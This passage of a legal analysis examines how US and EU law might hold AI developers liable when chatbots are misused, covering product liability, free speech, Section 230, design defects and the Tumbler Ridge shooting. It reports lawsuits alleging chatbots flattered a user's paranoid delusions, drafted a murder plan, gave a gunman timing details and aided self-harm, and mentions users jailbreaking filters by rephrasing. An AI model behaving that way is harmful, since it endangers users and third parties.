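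Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", as opposed to the ideas expressed in it. The mother could therefore claim that the app was defective because it did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and imitated human mannerisms. She could not base a product claim on what the characters said about sex or suicide. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a pedestrian had blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting a driver.

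The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement supporting the mother, says the ruling recognises that AI systems can be products. This is correct but omits Conway's limit. The limit is not very firm, because she reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", and a plaintiff could say the same about almost anything a chatbot writes.

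No appeals court reviewed the decision. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that Conway refused to certify an immediate appeal and that the parties settled in January 2026. Other judges do not have to follow her, and they had already disagreed about whether to treat social media as a product. In 2023 one California judge said Facebook was more like a service than a product, while another let product liability claims proceed over particular features of several platforms.

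### Chatbots and the First Amendment

The First Amendment restrains the government, and a court's award of damages counts as government action, so a company can invoke the amendment when a private person sues it. OpenAI did so in November 2026, when it asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

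This argument has a lot of precedent. Bereaved families have often sued over killings they blamed on films, music or games, and they have usually lost. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds that the case law strongly favors Character Technologies, which made the same argument in *Garcia*.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller can assert the rights of its customers. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She thought the company had compared its chatbot to a video game without explaining why the two were alike. Games receive protection because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. She also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether any human being makes the expressive choice to exclude a particular view when a platform tells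 an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts.

Conway therefore left the question open and could have reached a different answer after hearing evidence. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts her scepticism with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia judge seemed more willing to treat output as speech.

The free-speech group FIRE objected to Conway's approach. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, and that the output conveys those decisions to the user. This is convincing when a developer has trained its model to take a particular view or tone, but less so for an answer about ammunition that nobody at the company chose or foresaw. The argument from users' rights is stronger, because someone who reads an explanation of tax law benefits from it whether or not a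 person wrote it.

Even if a model's output is speech, the Constitution may not protect it. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks notes that not all speech is protected and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

The plaintiffs in the shooting suits also argue that they are challenging OpenAI's conduct. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting contends that the First Amendment does not shield that conduct. Her complaint, as Rinkerman summarises it, alleges among other things that ChatGPT had no adequate way to refer dangerous conversations to a person. That allegation would make sense even if everything ChatGPT wrote were protected speech.

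### Incitement and the murder manual

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked about "revengeance" at a filmed rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and are likely to produce it. The first condition means that the speaker must intend the crime.

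A chatbot's answers will rarely meet this test. A user who plans an attack over several weeks is not about to commit it, and the developer seldom wants him to. If *Brandenburg* were the only exception, the First Amendment would defeat nearly every claim based on a chatbot's answers to a criminal.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) provides another route to liability. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The woman's former husband had hired him. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders, and the trial judge dismissed the case because the book did not incite imminent violence.

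The federal appeals court for Maryland reversed that decision. It held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, and that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that gives detailed instructions with the purpose of helping people commit murder. For the purposes of its motion, Paladin had made the unusual concession that it intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out killings. The court thought a jury could have inferred that intent from the book and its marketing even without the concession. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial, and stopped selling the book.

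*Paladin* helps plaintiffs because a chatbot can give instructions at least as detailed as a manual's and adapt them to a user's plan. But the court warned that merely knowing or foreseeing that someone might misuse information may not be enough for liability. Otherwise, a chemistry publisher could be liable for a bomb made by a reader. As with inducement, a developer that trains its model to refuse requests about killing has a good answer to any claim that it intended to help a killer.

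Courts have occasionally allowed negligence claims over words. In 1975 California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had teenagers racing to find a travelling disc jockey, after two of them caused a fatal crash. The Ninth Circuit distinguished that case in *Winter*, the mushroom book case, noting that the California court had tied its decision closely to the live chase. A chatbot would be closer to the radio station than to the mushroom book if it guided a user through an attack as it happened, but not if it had answered general questions weeks earlier.

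### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. The section does not apply to intellectual property or federal criminal law, so it played no part in the copyright cases.

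The word "another" matters most for AI. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", so a service can share responsibility with its user and lose the protection. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit asked whether the service had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The website was responsible for requiring people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, but not for what they wrote in a blank comments box.

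This protection fits chatbots poorly because they compose their own sentences. If a user pastes in a threatening letter and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, the threat is still the user's. But if he asks for a plan to defraud pensioners, the model supplies the details that make his idea work, which looks like a material contribution. Developers can reply that the model only rearranges information from its training data, much of which other people wrote, but a journalist who learns everything from other people's books is still the author of the article.

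The Florida State complaint makes this argument in advance, contending, as Rinkerman recounts, that OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing ChatGPT's responses and that ChatGPT is not a passive store of other people's information. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, found that by April no company had seriously tested Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. Conway's order in *Garcia* does not discuss Section 230. In *Walters*, where ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, OpenAI relied on ordinary defamation law and won. Tran suggests that companies avoid the issue because a bad ruling would deprive them of a defence they want to keep.

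The speech defence is also in tension with Section 230. If a model's output expresses its developer's choices, as FIRE argues, that output is hard to describe as someone else's content. A developer could avoid the contradiction by relying only on its users' right to receive speech.

Courts still apply Section 230 to material that comes from others. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed claims that Google had advertised its app store as safe while it carried fraudulent cryptocurrency apps made by third parties, though the plaintiffs may amend their claims. By contrast, the Regional Court of Munich treated the AI summaries above Google's search results as Google's own content, according to Techdirt. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, a connection that none of the cited sources made. The court issued a temporary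 injunction, and German law has no equivalent of Section 230's broad protection.

Even where Section 230 applies, it has become less useful in California. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) explains that a company can no longer appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it the section's protection. The Ninth Circuit ruled this way in *California v. Meta* in August 2026 because it treated the section as a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A developer that is denied the protection may have to hand over its records and go through a trial before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 applies.

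### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs try to avoid all three defences by suing over how a company built its service. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media. Her lawyers blamed features the companies had designed, so the case was not about the content of particular posts, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to what other people had posted.

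Two older cases show that whether Section 230 protects an app's maker depends on the facts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let them sue because their claim did not depend on the content of any message. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man sued Grindr after his former boyfriend created fake dating profiles that sent strangers to the man's home. He argued that the app was defective because it lacked safeguards against this. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim because the harm came from what the former boyfriend had posted.

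A good test is whether the plaintiff can prove the company's fault without relying on what the output said. A claim about a missing age check passes. So does a claim that the company failed to review an account after an alarm, because the evidence is what the user wrote and what the company's staff did next. A claim that the model should have refused a question fails, even though refusal training is part of the model's design, because the complaint is that the model should have answered differently.

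Many misuse claims contain both kinds of allegation. The Florida State complaint objects to the lack of a route to a human reviewer and also alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman when the campus would be busiest. OpenAI can argue that the lack of a reviewer matters only because of what ChatGPT said. Even so, staff can review a dangerous account without changing what anyone else can read, whereas a duty to refuse questions about crowds would also affect event organisers and novelists. Courts therefore have more reason to apply the First Amendment to claims about refusals than to claims about account review.

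### The three defences in the test cases

In the chatbot case, the families should focus on the company's failure to act after its system flagged the killer's account. That negligence claim doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is a product or on what it said. If they sue over the answers about crowded places and weapons, Section 230 should not stop them, because the chatbot generated those answers. The First Amendment might, since they have no evidence that the company intended to help the killer.

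In the image case, the people in the photographs would gain little by calling the tool a product, because product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage. Section 230 is a weak defence, because the user supplied an ordinary photograph and the tool added the nudity that made it abusive. Free speech is the harder issue. Several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent, but there is less law on invented ones. In September 2026 a federal judge refused a request from Elon Musk's AI company to block Minnesota's ban on sexually explicit AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The ban remains in force while the company challenges it.

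In the open-weight case, Section 230 probably doesn't apply, because the criminals ran the altered model on their own computers and the developer provided them no online service. The developer could argue that publishing a model's files is itself speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's files are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, though researchers do learn from studying them. The hospital would answer that working code, not an idea, locked its computers, which makes the model look more like the compass in *Winter* than the mushroom book. Even if a court accepted that the model was a product, the hospital would still have to show that it was defective.

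## Design defects and foreseeable misuse

Under product liability law, a company can owe damages for an injury caused by its defective product even if it took reasonable care. Some defects affect a single item, such as a bottle with a hairline crack. Others lie in the design and affect every item made to that design. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Everyone who uses a given version of a model uses the same files, so a victim of misuse will nearly always claim that the design or the warnings were defective.

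In a design claim, the victim argues that the developer should have built the model differently. The victim does not have to prove that the developer wanted the crime, which is the hardest part of an inducement claim.

### Two tests for a bad design

California's leading case is *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on uneven ground when it began to tip. He jumped out, and falling lumber injured him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilisers and a roll bar. California's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways.

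Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product, used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors know without expert help that a car's brakes should not fail in a car park. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court confined this test to cases where everyday experience tells people how safe the product should be. It thought that ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel assembly should behave in a collision.

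Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the risks of a design against its benefits. It considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and whether it would have made the product less useful. Under *Barker*, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

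Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) puts that burden on the plaintiff, who must identify a "reasonable alternative design" that would have reduced the foreseeable risk and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Many states require something similar. The difference could decide AI cases, because only the developer can easily measure how a safeguard would have performed. If nobody measured it, the developer may lose in California, but the victim would probably lose in a state that follows the Restatement.

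The consumer-expectation test is awkward to apply to misuse. A criminal who asks a chatbot for help and gets it has received what he wanted. The victim may have expected better, but the test refers to consumers, and the victim may never have used a chatbot. California has allowed bystanders to bring product liability claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), partly because they cannot inspect or choose the product that injures them. But that right to sue does not settle whose expectations count. Most people probably expect a chatbot to refuse to help plan a murder, but they may also know that users can trick it. A judge who followed *Soule* could well decide that the quality of refusals is too technical for this test and tell the jury to apply the risk-utility test instead.

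### When misuse defeats the claim

Manufacturers have to account for misuse they can reasonably foresee. People stand on chairs, so a chair should not collapse when they do. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. AI developers can rarely claim that misuse was unforeseeable, since they test their models for it.

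Plaintiffs have a harder time winning when the misuse was a deliberate crime, and the best precedents for AI developers concern fertiliser. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the towers' owner sued fertiliser manufacturers, arguing that they could have used additives to make their products harder to turn into explosives. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing made a similar claim. Federal appeals courts rejected both claims, in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) and *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because they treated the bombers' crimes as superseding causes. In the Oklahoma case, the judges also saw no sign that the fertiliser was less safe than its ordinary buyers expected. Fertiliser is closely comparable to a general-purpose model because it is a very useful product that a few people use to kill, and the plaintiffs had proposed a safer version.

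A California appeals court was more receptive in *Collins v. Navistar* (2013). A teenager had thrown a lump of concrete from an overpass through a truck's windscreen, badly injuring the driver. The court revived the driver's claim that the manufacturer should have designed a stronger windscreen. It reasoned that a manufacturer can foresee objects hitting a windscreen, even though a crime caused this impact.

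The truck in *Navistar* was not the weapon, whereas the AI model would be in most misuse cases, but a safeguard resembles the truck's windscreen because both are meant to resist a known danger. A fertiliser manufacturer learns nothing about what its customers intend, while a hosted chatbot may receive a bomber's whole plan in writing. The more the user reveals, the less the developer can rely on the fertiliser cases.

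Assembly Bill 316, a 2025 California law, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore cannot escape liability merely because no employee chose the chatbot's answer. The law matters more for rogue agents than for misuse, since in a misuse case the developer blames the user. Developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

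### How California exempted guns

A legislature can exempt a product from the risk-utility test. California did this for guns from 1983 to 2002 through section 1714.4 of its Civil Code, which defeated the plaintiffs' claim in *Merrill v. Navegar*. Without the statute, a jury could in theory have decided that a cheap handgun did more harm than good and made its manufacturer pay for every shooting.

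The exemption was narrower than the later federal immunity. It expressly preserved claims based on "the improper selection of design alternatives", so a plaintiff could still argue that a pistol needed a better safety catch. This exception did not help the *Merrill* plaintiffs, who objected to any sale of the pistol to the public. When the legislature repealed section 1714.4, it also declared that gun companies owe ordinary care in design and marketing. Congress overrode much of that change three years later.

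The distinction in section 1714.4 would suit AI better than a general immunity. To decide whether a developer should have released a general-purpose model at all, a jury would have to judge everything that millions of people do with it. The jury could much more easily decide whether the developer should have added a particular filter. A legislature could bar the first kind of claim and keep the second.

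### Risk-utility for a chatbot

If the families in the chatbot case bring a risk-utility claim, they first need to name an alternative design. "A safer model" is too vague to test. They could propose a filter that reads the whole conversation and blocks answers about crowds, timing and weapons once a user has talked about killing people. A separate filter is easier to assess than retraining, because retraining can change how a model answers unrelated questions.

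The best evidence that a filter was feasible is that the developer already used one for other content. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI over his suicide, allege that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Earlier versions of a model can also show that a safeguard was feasible. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* reports that ChatGPT sometimes refused to answer questions about drug use before GPT-4o, the version that allegedly gave the teenager in that case more direct guidance.

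Neither comparison is conclusive. Recognising a song lyric is simpler than recognising despair, and the earlier version may also have refused nurses and worried parents. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises the more general difficulty that no engineer wrote the line of code that produced a given answer. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how little developers understand about why a model chooses particular words. This makes it hard to say what went wrong inside the model. It matters less for an external filter, because experts can test whether the filter works without explaining the model.

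The families next have to estimate how much misuse the filter would have stopped. Their experts could run the killer's own messages through the model with the filter switched on. They would need to do this many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. They would also need the exact version he used, which the company may have withdrawn. Even then, the replay would not show how he would have responded to a refusal. He might have rephrased his question, tried another chatbot or given up. The developer's records of testers trying to get round the filter would show how easily users can do so by rephrasing a request. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects plaintiffs to seek such records, along with internal safety evaluations and messages about known risks.

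The third quantity is the lawful use that the filter would block. Novelists, event organisers and police trainers all ask about violence and crowds. Developers can estimate how often the filter would wrongly stop such users by running it on real traffic without blocking anyone and having people review a sample of the conversations it flags. They can also use test sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Even a filter that wrongly stops only one lawful conversation in ten thousand would stop ten thousand a day on a service that handles a hundred million.

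Rival models' refusal rates are useful evidence of a design defect only if they cover both harmful and legitimate requests. A rival that refuses 95% of requests for help with an attack, compared with 80% for another model, may also refuse a third of questions from crime writers. Each model must also be asked the same questions the same number of times, since a vendor can pick a test that favors its own model.

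The jury then has to weigh a small reduction in the risk of a massacre against a great many minor inconveniences. The balance depends partly on the form of the refusal, because an event organiser who gets a follow-up question about her plans loses much less than one who loses her account. Some proposed changes would block very little. McGuireWoods (2025) describes one of the suicide cases, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the user over to a human but never connected him to one. Providing that handover would cost money but would not block any answers.

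The California Supreme Court recently held that drug companies have no duty to bring an allegedly safer alternative to market sooner, according to Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities*. An AI developer could cite the ruling if victims complain that it delayed releasing a safer model. But the patients in that case did not claim that the drug they took was defective, so victims who say the released model was defective would be making a different argument.

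California also lets plaintiffs in strict liability cases use a company's later improvements as evidence. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence to avoid punishing companies for fixing a problem, unless, for example, the company denies that the improvement was feasible. Developers update hosted models constantly, so plaintiffs in California state courts may have an unusually large amount of this evidence.

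### Why warnings seldom protect third parties

A failure-to-warn claim requires a risk that the manufacturer knew about or that experts could have known about at the time. A warning works when its reader can avoid the danger and wants to. For example, "Do not mix with bleach" protects someone cleaning a bathroom. But a notice that a chatbot can help people plan attacks would not deter an attacker and might encourage him.

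Victims of misuse do not see a product's warning, and even if they did, they could hardly avoid every stranger who uses a chatbot. Law360 reports that OpenAI makes a related argument in the Florida State University case, that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Warning the police about a particular user might have prevented it, but that would be a duty to act on what a company knows about a person, and a better product label would not satisfy it.

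Warnings can do more to protect people who intend no harm than to stop people who do. A message that a voice may be cloned might protect the target of a fraud if it plays during the call, but a label on the website where the fraudster made the recording would not. A warning also doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have removed the danger, so a developer with a workable filter should not be able to rely on a line in its terms of service instead.

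### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Most of the product liability suits against OpenAI concern injured users. The suit over Suzanne Adams's death is more relevant to misuse because the ChatGPT user killed someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who lived in Connecticut with Adams, his 83-year-old mother, beat and strangled her in August 2025 and then killed himself. Her heirs are suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

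First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed that suit in a California state court in December 2025. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with eleven others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that the bank and Adam Raine's father opposed the grouping. It also stayed all twelve cases and halted further challenges to the complaints until a judge took charge of the group. The order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective. Tech Justice Law, which represents several plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October 2026 and expects them to join the group.

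The bank had some reason to want to keep its suit out of the group. The plaintiffs in the suits that prompted the grouping allege that certain features of ChatGPT made users dependent on it, such as its memory of earlier conversations, its human-like manner and its tendency to agree with users ("sycophancy"). Evidence that these features harm users does not necessarily show that they endanger the users' relatives.

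Federal judge Richard Seeborg drew the same distinction in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which Soelberg's own estate brought in December 2025. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of the bank's suit, but Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that a design could encourage violence against others without encouraging suicide, or the reverse. A failure-to-warn claim also depends on which risk OpenAI knew about, and it might have known that its chatbot could endanger Soelberg but not that it could endanger his mother.

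Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, correctly lists this ruling as the denial of a motion to dismiss. But the motion was about which court should go first, so the ruling does not show that the design claim is sound. The firm now lists William Orrick as the judge in charge.

The consumer-expectation test is easier for Soelberg's estate to use than for Adams's. Soelberg's complaint alleges that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions and put family members in danger, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Soelberg was a consumer. Because Adams was not, her estate has to rely on her rights as a bystander or on the risk-utility test, under which it doesn't matter whether the victim was a customer.

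Her estate has a fairly good risk-utility argument. The chatbot could have questioned the delusions, suggested a doctor or ended the conversation, and Hagens Berman says that OpenAI had similar safeguards for other topics. Few people have a lawful need for a chatbot to confirm that their mother is trying to kill them. But it is hard to tell a delusion from a true account, and a chatbot that doubted everyone who accused a relative would fail people who really are in danger at home. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit over a North Carolina murder plot, which alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusion that her husband was abusive and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him. Refusing to write the plan is easier than detecting the delusion, because a chatbot can refuse without deciding whether the abuse was real.

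Causation may be the bigger problem for Adams's estate. Soelberg's mental health had been declining since 2018, so OpenAI could argue that he might have killed his mother anyway. OpenAI made a similar argument in the Raine case. It pointed to the boy's earlier suicidal thoughts and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, Bloomberg Law, 2025).

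Other non-users are bringing similar claims. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a stalking victim is suing over another person's use of ChatGPT, alleging defective design and failure to warn. Plaintiffs often plead each theory twice, once as strict liability and once as negligence, as in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). This protects them if a court accepts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software-based service".

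### The European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems, whether people download them or use them over the internet. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers injuries from earlier products.

A developer may still argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the preamble excludes. In *VI v. KRONE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because software composes the answer, but a court would have to decide whether the victim is complaining about the software or the advice.

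Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, and that public would include Adams as much as her son. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and any relevant safety rules. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, so a rival model's higher refusal rate would not be enough.

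Foreseeable use may be the main obstacle for victims of misuse. The Directive's preamble counts "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances" as foreseeable use, but its examples are a distracted machine operator and a child. Another passage, on when courts should presume a defect, describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer could argue that a murder is predictable but not lawful. Victims could answer that foreseeable use is only one of the circumstances courts consider, and that people are entitled to expect a chatbot to resist criminals when its developer says it does. Under the Directive, a product can also be defective because hackers can exploit it, and vulnerability to jailbreaks is arguably the same kind of weakness.

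In Europe, if the victim proves a defect, the criminal's part in the harm does not reduce what the developer owes. The preamble's example is a third party who exploits a security flaw. California law is less generous to victims. Under a 1986 law, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for non-financial harm such as pain and grief. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked outside a bar recovered only part of those damages from the bar, because the jury had put 75% of the fault on the attacker and 20% on the bar. A bereaved family could therefore win against an AI developer in California and still collect little for its grief, while in Europe the developer would owe the full amount that national law allows.

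The Directive also helps victims get evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence it holds, and even to compile new documents from its data. An order could cover the test results and counts of over-refusals that a risk-utility argument needs. The court must presume that the product is defective if the company does not comply with the order, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule.

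Another presumption is aimed at complicated technology. If proof is excessively difficult despite the company's disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the product is likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The preamble mentions machine learning, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to qualify for the presumption. The company can rebut every presumption.

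Under the state-of-the-art defence, a company is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. A developer controls a hosted model for as long as it can update the model, so it has to keep up with new research after release. The defence does not cover a defect that could be discovered but not fixed. Every developer knows that jailbreaks exist, so a developer would do better to argue that the public is not entitled to expect a model that cannot be jailbroken.

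Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A victim generally can't rely on a directive alone to sue a private company. If a country misses the deadline, victims there would have to sue under its existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The Directive also has large gaps. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, or loss of data. The Directive excludes property used solely for work and any data used for work. Fraud victims who lose only money have no claim under it. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it on 11 February 2025, according to Law360. Negligence claims therefore depend on national law.

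### The test cases in California and Europe

In the chatbot case, the families' claim about the missing filter would be stronger in California than in a state that follows the Restatement, because California would require the company to justify its design. The company could still win by showing that the filter would block many lawful conversations and that the killer could have found the same facts on a map. It would also raise a First Amendment defense, because the families want the chatbot to give different answers. In Europe, the families could demand the company's test results, and the killer's crime would not reduce their damages. But they would first have to persuade a court that planning an attack counts as a foreseeable use, or that the chatbot was defective even if that use was not foreseeable.

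The image case has the clearest alternative design. The company could keep its permissive mode for invented figures and block nudity when a subscriber uploads a photograph of a real person. This would also restrict artists who work with consenting models, but the company could let those models confirm their consent. The argument is good, but it would be of little use in California, where product liability rarely covers humiliation and distress. The Directive also excludes violations of privacy, but it covers medically recognised harm to mental health, so a woman could claim if the humiliation led to diagnosed depression but not if she didn't become ill.

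In the open-weight case, the hospital and the patient would struggle to name an alternative design if the developer knew of no way to make refusals permanent. The developer could have left material about hacking out of the training data, but that would have made the model less useful to the staff who defend hospitals from cyberattacks. It could have kept the model on its own servers, but then researchers could not have studied or adapted it freely. In California, the developer would have to prove that these benefits outweigh the risk, and it has plenty of evidence. In Europe, the hospital could not claim because it is not a natural person. The patient could claim for her physical injury if she could show that the model was defective when the developer published it.

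## Duties once a developer knows of a dangerous user

If the families in the chatbot case sue over the company's failure to act on its alarm, they will have to show that the company owed them a duty. The obstacle is that private citizens ordinarily have no legal duty to protect others from crime, even when a phone call would be enough. For example, a customer in a bar who overhears a man planning to burn down a neighbour's house has no legal duty to warn the neighbour or call the police.

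A general duty to intervene would have no obvious limit, since everyone else in the bar heard the man too, and most people are bad at telling a threat from a boast. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court explained that a defendant who did not create the danger has no duty to protect others from it without a special relationship to the victim or the wrongdoer. A defendant who helped to create the danger is not a bystander and cannot rely on this rule.

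### Exceptions to the bystander rule

The best-known special relationship is between therapist and patient. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They soon let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her that October. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists who conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

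California has since narrowed this duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a boy who had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day of being released. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened anyone in particular. A state statute now limits a therapist's liability to cases where the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

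Negligent entrustment, which the firearms Act lets victims plead against gun sellers, does not require a special relationship. Under section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, it applies to anyone who supplies a chattel, meaning a movable object, and "knows or has reason to know" of the physical danger. "Reason to know" means that the supplier must draw the obvious inference from facts it already has, but does not have to look for more.

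Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) is broader. It covers conduct that is careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), contractors left a bulldozer unlocked overnight, and some drunk young men started it and could not stop it. California's Supreme Court held that the contractors had a duty to secure it.

Section 19 fits a hosted chatbot best, because the victim is complaining about the company's own conduct in continuing to answer. Section 390 fits less well, since a user of an online service never takes possession of an object. However, a developer provides new help with every answer and can stop at any time, whereas someone who lends a car usually can't get it back in time.

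A precedent about a website favours developers. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying heroin from a dealer he had met on a discussion site. The Ninth Circuit held that the site owed him no duty, partly because its recommendations and notifications treated drug discussions like any others. A chatbot that helps a user write a plan does more than introduce two people, but a developer could still argue that it treated a dangerous user like everyone else, at least until one of its employees read the user's messages.

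### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed and closed the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

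Newsday reports that OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" when it closed the account.

The plaintiffs dispute this. McIntyre reports their allegation that two of the employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon did not address whether the reviewers had recommended contacting the authorities.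 Such a recommendation from trained staff would be strong evidence that OpenAI recognised the danger.

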